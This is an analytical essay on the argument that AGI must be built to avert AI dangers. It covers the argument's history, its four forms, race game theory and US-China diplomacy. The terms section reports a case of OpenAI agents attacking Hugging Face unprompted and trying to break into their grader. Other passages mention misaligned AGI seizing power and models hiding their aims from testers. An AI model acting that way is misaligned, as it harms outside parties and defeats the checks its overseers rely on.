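# The claim that AGI is needed to avert AI dangers: the argument, its critics and its use as a reason to accelerate

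## What the claim says and the terms it uses

The necessity claim is that protecting people from the dangers of AI requires building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at most or all cognitive tasks. Most of its supporters take those dangers very seriously. They expect somebody to build AGI in any case, and they think the world will be safer if careful people build it too, or build it first. Critics answer that this reasoning intensifies the race that makes AI dangerous.

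The position looks paradoxical, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the plainest example. In October 2026, as it prepared to sell shares to the public, Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. A month earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), he complained that researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic can see the hazards but carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and chose to stay, agreed with Coxon about the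 danger. He replied that he personally thought the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was above 10%, and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe.

In *Claude's Constitution*, the document Anthropic uses to shape Claude's behaviour, Askell and Carlsmith call the company's position "a calculated bet". The reasoning is that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the front than to leave that place to others. This position is not contradictory, since a person can fear a technology and still think that building it is their least bad option. Whether the bet is a good one depends on several premises that people often conflate.

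### The terms

Writers disagree about how high to set the bar for AGI. *Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), counts a system as AGI only if it is at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain and can pursue complex goals on its own over long periods. Anthropic's staff tend to write "powerful" or "transformative" AI instead of AGI. The choice matters because the claim that AGI is necessary implies that no weaker system would be enough, and a higher bar means that more systems count as weaker.

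Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks. The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) reports that President Trump issued an order in September 2026 rebranding AI as "Super Intelligence" across US federal agencies. This political use of the term is unrelated to the technical threshold.

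A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are the usual examples.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, and misalignment is the failure to do so. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) discusses one case, in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face. Nobody had asked them to, and the attack was unrelated to their task. The agents also tried to break into the program that was grading them.

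Misuse is harm that people cause by using an AI system. In its share prospectus, Anthropic listed malware, phishing and attacks on infrastructure, and added that misuse in biology could do even greater harm. An aligned system can still be misused, because it does what its user wants and the user may want something terrible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore distinguish between a catastrophe in which a misaligned AGI seizes power and one in which a malevolent group uses an aligned AGI to dominate everyone else. A defence against misalignment may be useless against misuse, and vice versa.

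Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then speed up the next round. Amodei believes it has been the main cause of much faster progress since about the summer of 2026. If he is right, a lead (the time by which one developer or country is ahead of the next) becomes more valuable, because being a few months ahead then means a larger difference in capability.

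### The argument in steps

People seldom state the whole argument in one place. Put together from its parts, it runs as follows.

1. Somebody will build dangerous AI, whatever any single company decides.
2. Who builds it, and how, affects the outcome.
3. AI of similar power is necessary, either to counter the dangerous AI or to learn how to make such AI safe.
4. Nothing less dangerous would be enough: no law, treaty, weaker AI or ordinary defence.
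5. So careful people should build AGI, and soon.

People who build AI have publicly made much of this argument. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) states step 1 without qualification, calling humanity's passage to powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable". Askell and Carlsmith are more guarded and write "if". The fullest statement of step 2 is in a later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that AI development carries fixed odds of disaster. He argues that whether a criminal can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how the developer tested them. Whether people lose control of a model, he says, depends on how carefully they train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something seems wrong. He adds that AI systems are likely to be "among our best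 tools" against AI that other people build carelessly or use with bad intent.

"Among our best tools" is a much weaker claim than "the only tool", and the argument needs step 4 to get from the first to the second. Without it, the argument shows at most that AGI would help, and we would then have to compare AGI, which might also kill everyone, with everything else that helps. Amodei does argue part of the case for step 4, since he considers a stop or pause in AI development both infeasible and undesirable. But he also asks for legislation, outside evaluators and coordination between countries, so he does not expect AI to provide the protection by itself, and his position is weaker than the full claim that AGI is necessary.

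The list also leaves out the premise that careful people can succeed. Good intentions don't help if the careful builder's AGI turns out as dangerous as the careless one's. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes possibilities ranging from worlds in which safety is easy to worlds in which it is essentially unsolvable, and concludes that in the unsolvable case nobody should develop or deploy very advanced AI. Amodei likewise writes that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that safe AI was possible. This condition is hard to apply because, as Anthropic also pointed out, the worst case might look just like the best case until very powerful systems already exist.

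### Four forms of the claim

Supporters of the claim have different things in mind when they imagine what a careful AGI would do, and the argument changes accordingly.

In the defence form of the claim, good AI counters bad AI. Suppose criminals use a very capable model to search a hospital's software for flaws that nobody knows about. The hospital uses an equally capable model to find and repair the flaws first. The defender does not need to be ahead of everyone else, and any number of hospitals, banks and governments could have such a model at once.

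In the lead form of the claim, careful developers should be ahead of careless ones. For example, a safety-minded company with the best model in the world could spend three months testing it before release because no rival is close. A careless company in the same position would release it on the first day. It is enough that the careful company holds the lead instead of a worse one, and its AI does not have to fight anything. The "calculated bet" belongs to this form. Amodei adds another mechanism, the "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy a successful company's good practices because they want the same recruits and customers.

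The research form of the claim is that safety work requires the real systems. Researchers cannot find out whether an AI cleverer than its testers would hide its aims from them by studying a model that is not clever enough to try. Anthropic gave this as a major reason for its existence, arguing that many of the most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) quotes the computer scientist Michael Littman, who in 2015 compared designing protections against AGI to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. Littman concluded that serious work on AGI safety was futile for the time being, not that AGI should be built. Reaching Anthropic's conclusion from his premise also requires believing that somebody will build AGI regardless, because otherwise nobody would need to know how to make it safe.

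In the guardian form, the first government or company to have an AGI uses it to find every other project that is training one and shut them all down. This form requires more assumptions than the others. Besides the numbered steps, it requires that the AGI's holder gain a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough to dominate everyone else, and that the holder can be trusted with it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being first to AGI would bring such an advantage.

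| Form | 1. Somebody will build it | 2. The builder matters | 3. Similar power is necessary | 4. Nothing less is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | Yes | Only in that the defending AI must be aligned | Yes, to counter | Yes: ordinary security and weaker AI fall short |
| Lead | Yes | Yes, this is the heart of it | No | Yes: rules and treaties fall short |
| Research | Yes | Only in that somebody must put safety first | Yes, to learn | Yes: theory and small models fall short |
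| Guardian | Yes | Yes, more than in any other form | Yes, to stop rivals | Yes: agreement between rivals falls short |

The forms rest on different steps, so an objection can defeat one without affecting another. For example, proof that ordinary security measures can hold off AI attackers would badly weaken the defence form but hardly affect the research form.

### Claims that resemble it

Many people want AGI because it could improve human welfare. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. This is a serious argument, but it differs from the necessity claim. Here the danger of AI is a risk to accept for the sake of the cures, whereas in the necessity claim it is the reason to build AGI. If AI turned out to be perfectly safe, the case from curing disease would be stronger,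 but the necessity claim would have no basis. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy make a related argument when they suggest that a safe superintelligence might solve all the other threats to human existence, which, like disease, come from outside AI.

The claim that AGI is needed can also be confused with the claim that existing AI tools are useful. Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years models have gone from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. Attackers already use such models to find vulnerabilities, as Anthropic told its investors, and defenders can use them to look for the same ones. If anything, this counts against the need for AGI, because nobody needs AGI for a job that an existing tool does well enough. Supporters of the claim that AGI is needed have to argue that such tools will stop being enough once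 attackers have something stronger.

Finally, some people want to press ahead because they do not think AI is dangerous. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, who firmly reject this view, collect the arguments for it: superintelligence is centuries away, or impossible, or less urgent than present problems such as bias and unemployment. People who hold this view may favour the same policies as believers in the necessity claim, and may even sign the same letters, but they do not need the claim because they see no danger to avert.

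### "Needed" and "sooner"

Step 5 contains two conclusions, that careful people should build AGI and that they should do it soon. The earlier steps do not establish the second. AGI could be necessary and still be better built later, if the extra time makes it safer.

Amodei runs a frontier AI developer and does not want to stop development, but since September 2026 he has argued for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting it. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. He also denies that his strategy was ever to rush to build a safe AI before others could finish an unsafe one.

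A government can also support racing to AGI without believing that AGI is needed to avert AI dangers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify four assumptions behind the view that a country should race: that AGI is feasible soon, that sole control of it brings a decisive strategic advantage, that the nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets this advantage, and that some rival is already racing or probably will. None of these concerns protection from AI itself, so a government could accept all four without having considered misalignment.

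"Soon" can mean "before our rivals" or "at an early date". The lead and guardian forms of the claim call for being first, which is possible even if the whole field moves slowly. The defence form requires protective AI to be ready when dangerous AI arrives, so if the dangerous AI comes later, the protection can too. The research form arguably favours slow progress at the end, because researchers will want as much time as possible with systems near human level before anything stronger appears.

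To justify an earlier date, a supporter must also argue that waiting does harm, for example because a careless rival will finish at a certain time whatever anyone else does, and that hurrying will not reduce safety more than it improves it. But the rival's date may not be fixed. Amodei concedes that his Race to the Top works best for the leading company, and that a leading company speeds up the whole field.

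## How the claim arose, from early AI safety writing to the AI companies

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was the first organisation to make the argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded it in 2000 to speed up the development of AI. He soon came to fear that a superintelligent system could endanger humanity, and decided that somebody had to build a safe one first.

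### Friendly AI before unfriendly AI

Yudkowsky (2001) set out his reasons in the nearly book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. "Friendly AI" was his name for AI that benefits people and does not harm them, however intelligent it becomes. He was replying in part to Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, who had proposed in 2000 that we "relinquish" dangerous technologies such as AI. Yudkowsky objected to the "we". He wrote that the United States and most other countries might ban AI, but growing computing power would still bring it within reach of countries that ignored the ban, then of smaller factions, and then of "a lone hacker in a basement". A ban, he argued, would give the advantage to people less likely to care whether their AI was friendly. This is the lead form of the claim, applied to rivals whom a ban would not stop.

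Yudkowsky also based his case for an early date on computing power. He argued that more computing power reduces how clever a researcher must be to build an AI, because brute force can replace insight, but not how clever one must be to make it friendly, because that depends on design and understanding. In 2001 he thought building an AI was the harder task, so anyone who managed it could probably make it friendly too. As computers improved, people who could not make an AI friendly would become able to build one. He concluded that friendly AI should arrive soon after AI first became feasible.

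He also estimated that making an AI friendly would take at most a tenth of the programmer-hours needed for the rest of the project, so a careless rival would gain little speed by skipping that work. The argument depends heavily on this estimate, because if safety takes a lot of time and labor, a careful project will tend to finish after a careless one.

Yudkowsky worried that people would choose a worse gamble because it offered some hope of no risk. In his example, one policy has a 5% chance of avoiding the danger entirely and a 95% chance of leading to a 90% risk of catastrophe, for a total risk of 85.5% (0.95 × 0.90). The alternative is a definite 20% risk, which is much lower but feels worse because nobody can escape it. The numbers are illustrative, and the comparison supports building AI only if a ban is that unlikely to work and careful builders can keep the risk that low.

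Yudkowsky expected the friendly AI to guard against hostile ones. He reasoned that if there were many independent superintelligences, one of them would sooner or later be an aggressor. He therefore thought that a friendly AI would probably become a "Sysop", a kind of operating system for the solar system that would step in to prevent such aggression. This was an early version of the claim, with the AI as guardian, although he left the decision to become a Sysop to the AI and not to its programmers.

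*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes the rival as a tinkerer who finds a few techniques that work, perhaps without understanding why, and combines them into a system that improves itself. The institute hoped to solve the technical problems and launch a safe superintelligence before anyone did that. Yudkowsky also warned that without a technical solution, the designer's intentions would be irrelevant to the outcome, a point that became important later.

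Yudkowsky's best-known early statement is *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter in an Oxford University Press book on global catastrophes. In it, he distinguished strategies that need everyone to cooperate from those that need a majority and those that need only a small group with enough talent and money. He described two situations in which a small group might be enough. In one, the first AI to pass some threshold of intelligence determines what happens to everybody, and a friendly one can keep hostile AIs from arising or doing harm. This combines the lead and guardian forms. In the other, human institutions can reliably tell friendly AIs from unfriendly ones and give the friendly ones power that people can take back. People could then choose their allies among many AIs, which is closer to the defence form.

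In an online exchange with Yudkowsky in the late 2000s, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, predicted that anyone who tried to solve friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. He also thought that solving it would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a group that insisted on solving it first was unlikely to win the race to AGI. With the first objection, Legg anticipated the research form of the claim. The second contradicts Yudkowsky's 2001 estimate that safety would add little time.

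By 2010 the institute was less dismissive of cooperation. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) still thought a treaty restricting AI would be hard to enforce, because AI offered such large benefits and competitive advantages. They therefore continued to promote friendly AI. But they feared an arms race in which the competitor most willing to sacrifice safety for speed might win, and they listed international cooperation among the subjects that deserved research.

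### Bostrom on the order of technologies

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, gave these ideas a much wider audience with his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He recommended "differential technological development", slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that reduce danger, especially danger from other technologies. Applying this principle, he preferred that superintelligence arrive before advanced nanotechnology, which might let people build devastating weapons from molecular parts. A safe superintelligence could protect people from nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safe. Yudkowsky had made the same comparison in 2001.

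Suppose, for illustration, that nanotechnology carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and superintelligence a 20% risk. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, and its chance of survival is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. If superintelligence comes first and then removes the danger of nanotechnology, the chance of survival is 80%.

Like the argument from curing disease, this one concerns a danger from outside AI, so it is not the necessity claim. It also does not imply that superintelligence should be rushed, since superintelligence could come late as long as nanotechnology came later still. Bostrom thought a later date would leave more time to work out how to control superintelligence, and he feared that rival projects in a race would cut back on safety. He wanted superintelligence to serve all of humanity, not only the project that built it.

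### OpenAI and "someone other than Google"

In early 2015 Sam Altman was running Y Combinator, a company that funds start-ups. In a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, which appeared in the first week of March according to Dataconomy's *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015), he asked governments to regulate the technology. He wrote that regulation would ideally "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", because what happened with the first such system seemed very important.

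Altman feared both deliberate misuse of machine intelligence, for instance to disrupt financial markets or air traffic control, and accidents with systems that nobody meant to be harmful. He favoured the lead form and avoided the guardian form, proposing that the first superhuman system should detect others under development but take no action against them. He thanked several people for reading drafts, "especially" Dario Amodei. They included Luke Muehlhauser, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), known until 2013 as the Singularity Institute.

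On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". (Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the message from the records of a later lawsuit.) If it was going to happen anyway, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" with many of the 50 or so best people in the field, with the technology belonging to the world through some sort of non-profit. Musk replied that it was "probably worth a conversation", and they announced OpenAI that December.

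The email contains little beyond the first two steps of the argument. Altman did not say what was wrong with Google, which had bought DeepMind the year before, or why a new project would be safer. He did promise that the project would support all regulation. A month later he described its mission as creating the first general AI and using it for "individual empowerment". He thought this distributed future was the safest.

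In another email, in February 2016, Musk told his co-founder Greg Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He wrote that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won, because its philosophy was "one mind to rule the world". In September 2017 Brockman and another co-founder, Ilya Sutskever, told Musk that they shared his fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship". But they objected that the structure Musk wanted for OpenAI would let Musk himself become a dictator. In these emails the founders feared that one person would misuse an obedient AGI, whereas Yudkowsky had worried mainly about misalignment.

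The founders' emails became public through a legal dispute between them. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for profit business* (2024) reports that Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, alleging that the company had strayed from its mission and become beholden to Microsoft. OpenAI responded by publishing some of the emails, and many more were released later in the litigation.

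OpenAI's public case in 2015 was closer to the defence form. *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a post by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander on his blog, Slate Star Codex, quotes it. OpenAI argued that most humans are good and can together contain a "Dr. Evil", a villain out to dominate the world, and that many AIs would probably stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. It thought a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else would be worse, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or Dr. Evil got hold of it. Alexander thought this missed the larger problem of whether anybody could control such an AI at all. He wrote that if Dr. Evil really managed to use a superintelligence for his own ends, people should "cry tears of joy", because someone would have solved the problem of control.

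An acquaintance sent Alexander's post to Musk in January 2016, and Musk forwarded it to his co-founders. Sutskever summarised the worry that, if AI made a sudden leap in ability and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware. He answered that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said "open" meant that everyone should share in the benefits, and that it was fine not to share the science. Musk agreed. This concession weakened the public case, because if OpenAI kept its most capable methods to itself, the many AIs that were supposed to restrain a bad actor might not exist when they were needed.

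### Anthropic and research at the frontier

Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016, and in 2021 he and several colleagues left to found Anthropic. Members of the founding team had led the training of GPT-3, one of the first large language models, and developed "scaling laws", which describe how AI models improve predictably as developers make them larger and train them on more data. They therefore expected rapid progress to continue. In its *Core views on AI safety*, Anthropic warned that such progress could set off races in which companies or countries deploy AI systems that nobody can trust.

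Anthropic's main reason for training frontier models was the research form of the claim. It gave three reasons why smaller models were not enough, besides the problems that might arise only near human level. First, some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model critiques and revises its own answers according to written principles. Second, researchers need to see how safety methods change as models grow. Third, if large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expected that only work on large models could produce convincing evidence of it. Renting access to another company's model would not be enough either, because researchers need to inspect and retrain the model itself.

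Anthropic acknowledged that research meant to improve safety could speed up the release of dangerous technology, but that too much caution could leave the most safety-conscious researchers working on systems far behind the frontier. The 2023 statement requires only that Anthropic not fall far behind, whereas Altman's emails required OpenAI to be first. Anthropic intended the same research to supply the evidence for a halt if safety proved nearly impossible.

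### MIRI's reversal

By the time Anthropic published its statement, MIRI was abandoning its original strategy. It had come to believe that further AI development would lead to human extinction by default. In January 2024 it announced that during 2023 it had shifted its priorities from technical research towards policy and public communication. Although it had expected in 2010 that a treaty would be difficult to enforce, it was now campaigning for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans until people understood such systems much better and could secure them against misuse.

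Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, explained their position in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). On its website, they reply directly to the lead form in *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead*. They argue mainly that nobody understands AI systems well enough for good intentions to matter. No AI company, they write, has a safety manual based on a thorough understanding of how its system works and what could make it fail. They consider AI developers worse prepared in this respect than the staff of the Chernobyl nuclear plant, which still exploded. They also write that an AI does not pick up the values of "whoever's standing closest", so it makes no difference whether good or bad people build superintelligence.

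Yudkowsky had already written in 2004 that intentions were irrelevant without a technical solution. He later changed his mind about whether careful people could find that solution in time. In 2001 he expected friendliness to be a small part of the work, but in 2025 he and Soares gave AI researchers almost no chance of success. He also reversed his view of whether people could prevent AI from being built. In 2001 he assumed that no ban could hold, but he and Soares now write that stopping is possible and "might not even be all that hard".

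## The premise that someone will build AGI anyway

All four forms of the necessity claim assume that somebody will build dangerous AI whatever any one developer decides. Without this assumption the argument fails, because the simplest way to avoid the danger would be not to build the AI. But people mean different things when they say that somebody will build AGI anyway, and some of these meanings are much easier to defend than others.

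### Three versions of the premise

The strongest version of the premise is that nobody can stop AGI, even if all the major governments try together. Yudkowsky came close to this in 2001, when he argued that growing computing power would eventually put AI within reach of a lone hacker. A weaker version is that no company or country can stop AGI by itself, because others will carry on if it holds back. A third version is the forecast that people could stop AGI by acting together but won't.

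A company that wants to justify building AGI can rely on the modest claim that it cannot stop AGI alone. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would continue their work. But the company must also show that its absence would not delay AGI by much, since a delay of several years might be valuable.

The claim that an international agreement would be pointless depends on the strongest version of this premise. Countries usually make treaties because none of them can succeed alone, so the fact that one country cannot prevent AGI by itself is no argument against a treaty. For example, one fishing fleet cannot save a stock of cod by staying in port while the others go out, so governments agree on quotas.

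The forecast that someone will build AGI anyway justifies preparing for AGI, for instance by fixing hospital software before attackers can exploit it. But the forecast may be true only because the people making it are building AGI, so it does not justify building AGI.

In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues that if humanity could coordinate perfectly, people would not strictly need to know how to control AGI, because they could avoid every experiment with a real chance of producing an uncontrolled one. He does not think we are close to such coordination, since countries and companies have their own objectives. This obstacle is political, so it supports the forecast that someone will build AGI, but not the claim that nobody could stop it.

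Amodei considers a pause both infeasible and undesirable. His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that it can be built safely. These are reasons not to want a pause, but none of them shows that a pause is infeasible. He also wants the United States to pursue coordination with China on AI safety, which suggests that he does not hold the strongest version of the premise.

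Unlike a company, the United States government could pass a law that stopped OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at the same time. For the government, "others will carry on" therefore mostly means that China will, and what China does may depend on what the United States does.

### The race as a game

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum analyse this with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They imagine two rivals, such as countries, that can each race to AGI or hold back. They start with the payoffs that a supporter of racing would assign, then change them one at a time as they make their own arguments. They ask readers to focus on the order of the payoffs, not their exact size.

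| Payoff to one country | Supporter of racing | After counting the risks | After doubting the prize | After adding cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The supporter's payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival holds back, racing yields 4 instead of 3, and if the rival races, racing yields 2 instead of 0. Each country therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both end up with 2 when they could have had 3 by both holding back.

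Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first cut the payoff of a shared race from 2 to 1. They argue that a race increases several separate risks, and that solving alignment would remove only one of them. A country might start a war to prevent its rival from getting AGI, or a malevolent group might take control of an aligned AGI. AI that could locate nuclear submarines might tempt a government to destroy its enemy's weapons before the enemy could launch them. Racing also leaves less time for safety research: if it doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to work with AI at each level before something more powerful replaces it. These are serious drawbacks, but the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, so they do not change what either country should do.

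Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum next question the assumption, made by supporters of racing, that the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage. They doubt that a small lead would be enough, and they think a rival could prevent a large one by stealing the leader's models or sabotaging its data centres. They therefore lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as for mutual restraint, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. Racing is no longer strictly dominant, but it still never does worse than holding back and does better if the rival races, so a nervous government would still race.

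The case for restraint therefore depends on the last change, which raises the payoff of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 on the grounds that countries that cooperate could also develop safety techniques together and reduce the risk of war. The result is a stag hunt, or trust game, named after two hunters who can catch a stag only together, although either can catch a hare alone. Holding back is now a country's best response if its rival does the same, though racing is still best if the rival races. Any payoff above 3 would have the same effect, so the question is whether mutual restraint is better for a country than winning the race alone.

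A country could try to make its rival hold back by threatening it. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which states would sabotage any project that came close to superintelligence, and the expectation of sabotage would discourage everyone from trying. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might delay superintelligence, but they doubt that it would work permanently, because better algorithms and chips will eventually let people train dangerous systems without the huge data centres that make easy targets. The arrangement could also lead to war, especially if projects became so secure against hackers that only missiles could stop them.

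They have more confidence in cooperation. If each side can verify what the other is doing, and cheating brings penalties such as severe economic sanctions, neither has to rely on the other's good will. They admit that few concrete proposals exist for enforcement, which would have to be very strong if AGI really offered world domination.

If a country's rival is certain to race, their payoffs give the country 1 for racing and 0 for not racing. But they also note that human extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival, and they do not say whether the country should race.

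### When holding back pays

An example with invented numbers shows what the choice depends on. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 8 to each country. If no catastrophe follows, racing alone is worth 10, racing against a rival is worth 5, and staying out while the rival races is worth 2. A catastrophe is worth 0 to everyone. Let q1 be the chance of catastrophe when one country races and q2 the chance when both do.

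If the rival holds back, racing yields 10(1 − q1), which is more than 8 only if q1 is below 20%. If the rival races, racing too yields 5(1 − q2) and holding back yields 2(1 − q1).

| q1 | q2 | Race alone (restraint gives 8) | Join the rival's race | Stay out | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 9.0 | 3.5 | 1.8 | Race in any case (prisoner's dilemma) |
| 30% | 50% | 7.0 | 2.5 | 1.4 | Do what the rival does (trust game) |
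| 30% | 80% | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 | Hold back in any case |
| 10% | 70% | 9.0 | 1.5 | 1.8 | Race only if the rival holds back |

The game becomes one of trust when q1 is above 20% and joining a rival's race is still better than staying out. If q1 is 30%, joining is better as long as q2 is below 72%. Amodei estimates a 10% to 25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation. That range includes 20%, so people who roughly agree about the danger could still disagree about which game they are in.

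In the trust game, a country has to guess what its rival will do. With chances of 30% and 50%, holding back is better if the rival is more than about 52% likely to hold back too, because restraint gains 1 point if the rival also holds back and loses 1.1 points if the rival races.

The example treats a catastrophe as no worse than getting nothing. If a catastrophe is worth −10 instead, racing alone is tempting only when q1 is below 10%. In the second row of the table, joining the race now yields −2.5 and staying out yields −1.6. A country that regards extinction as far worse than losing should then hold back even if certain that its rival will race.

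### Why rivals cut corners

People usually assume that q2 is higher than q1, and *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) offers a simple model of why. In the model, several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and an upper limit, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

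Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The teams don't care who wins when e is 0, but a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Armstrong and colleagues calculate the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams. When µ and e both equal 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50%. The chance rises to 67% with three teams and 80% with five. If the two teams halve their enmity (e), they choose full safety and the risk disappears.

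Information can increase the risk, which rises from 50% to 67% if the two teams with full enmity learn their own capabilities, or everyone's. A leading team that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to cut corners. Extra teams usually increase the risk too, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors.

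The main result is that a new competitor usually increases the risk unless it also reduces enmity between the teams. This weakens the case for founding another company on the grounds that "somebody will build it anyway". But all the teams in the model value safety equally, so it does not show what a team that refused to cut corners would achieve. The model also assumes the premise, since some team always builds the AI and the teams cannot agree to stop.

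A lone team in this model would always choose full safety because it has nobody to beat, so q1 is zero. With q2 at 50%, the invented payoffs then produce a prisoner's dilemma. If the other side holds back, racing is worth 10 and restraint 8. If the other side races, joining is worth 2.5 and staying out 2. For the trust game to apply, AGI must be dangerous even to a builder under no pressure, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe. Someone who thinks haste is the main danger has good reason to fear a race, but also to want to be the only builder.

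### The China argument

Supporters of the premise often have China in mind. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Anthropic argued in a policy paper that democracies must lead in developing and deploying AI, and that the United States and its allies should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

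This argument concerns countries, so it does little to justify any one American company's work on AGI. If Anthropic had never existed, China would still have had to overtake OpenAI and Google. Even for the United States as a whole, the argument is sound only if China wants to build AGI and would continue if America held back, and the world would be worse off if China got there first.

The evidence from 2025 did not show that China was racing to AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no support for that view in Chinese rhetoric or in public evidence about investment and resources. They added that nobody was in a true AGI race at the time. Governments were spending relatively little on frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries, and developers let anyone download many of their best models. This evidence could not rule out a secret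 programme, and it is now more than a year old.

The signs from late 2026 are mixed. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, says that attackers are using "dangerous" Chinese models and that the best defence is for American labs to keep their lead. He also says China has ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it can buy under licence, because it is trying to build up its own chip industry. A country desperate to reach AGI first would presumably buy every good chip it could get, though one that expected a long contest and more export controls might prefer to make its own.

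Xi Jinping has publicly asked for more international regulation of AI than Donald Trump has. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Xi called for shared governance rules in July. When the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, he asked for coordination to keep AI under human control. Trump said there that he opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. Xi's statements are weak evidence of what China would do, because a country that is behind benefits from rules that slow the leader. Still, anyone who argues that America must race because China would refuse restraint now has to explain Trump's refusal of global rules.

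The US and Chinese governments have begun to cooperate to some extent. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, with a fourth meeting expected in Miami in December, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). At their September meeting they created a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes closely matching statements from both governments. Bessent later said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the Shenzhen meeting, he announced that both presidents wanted humans involved in any major military action.

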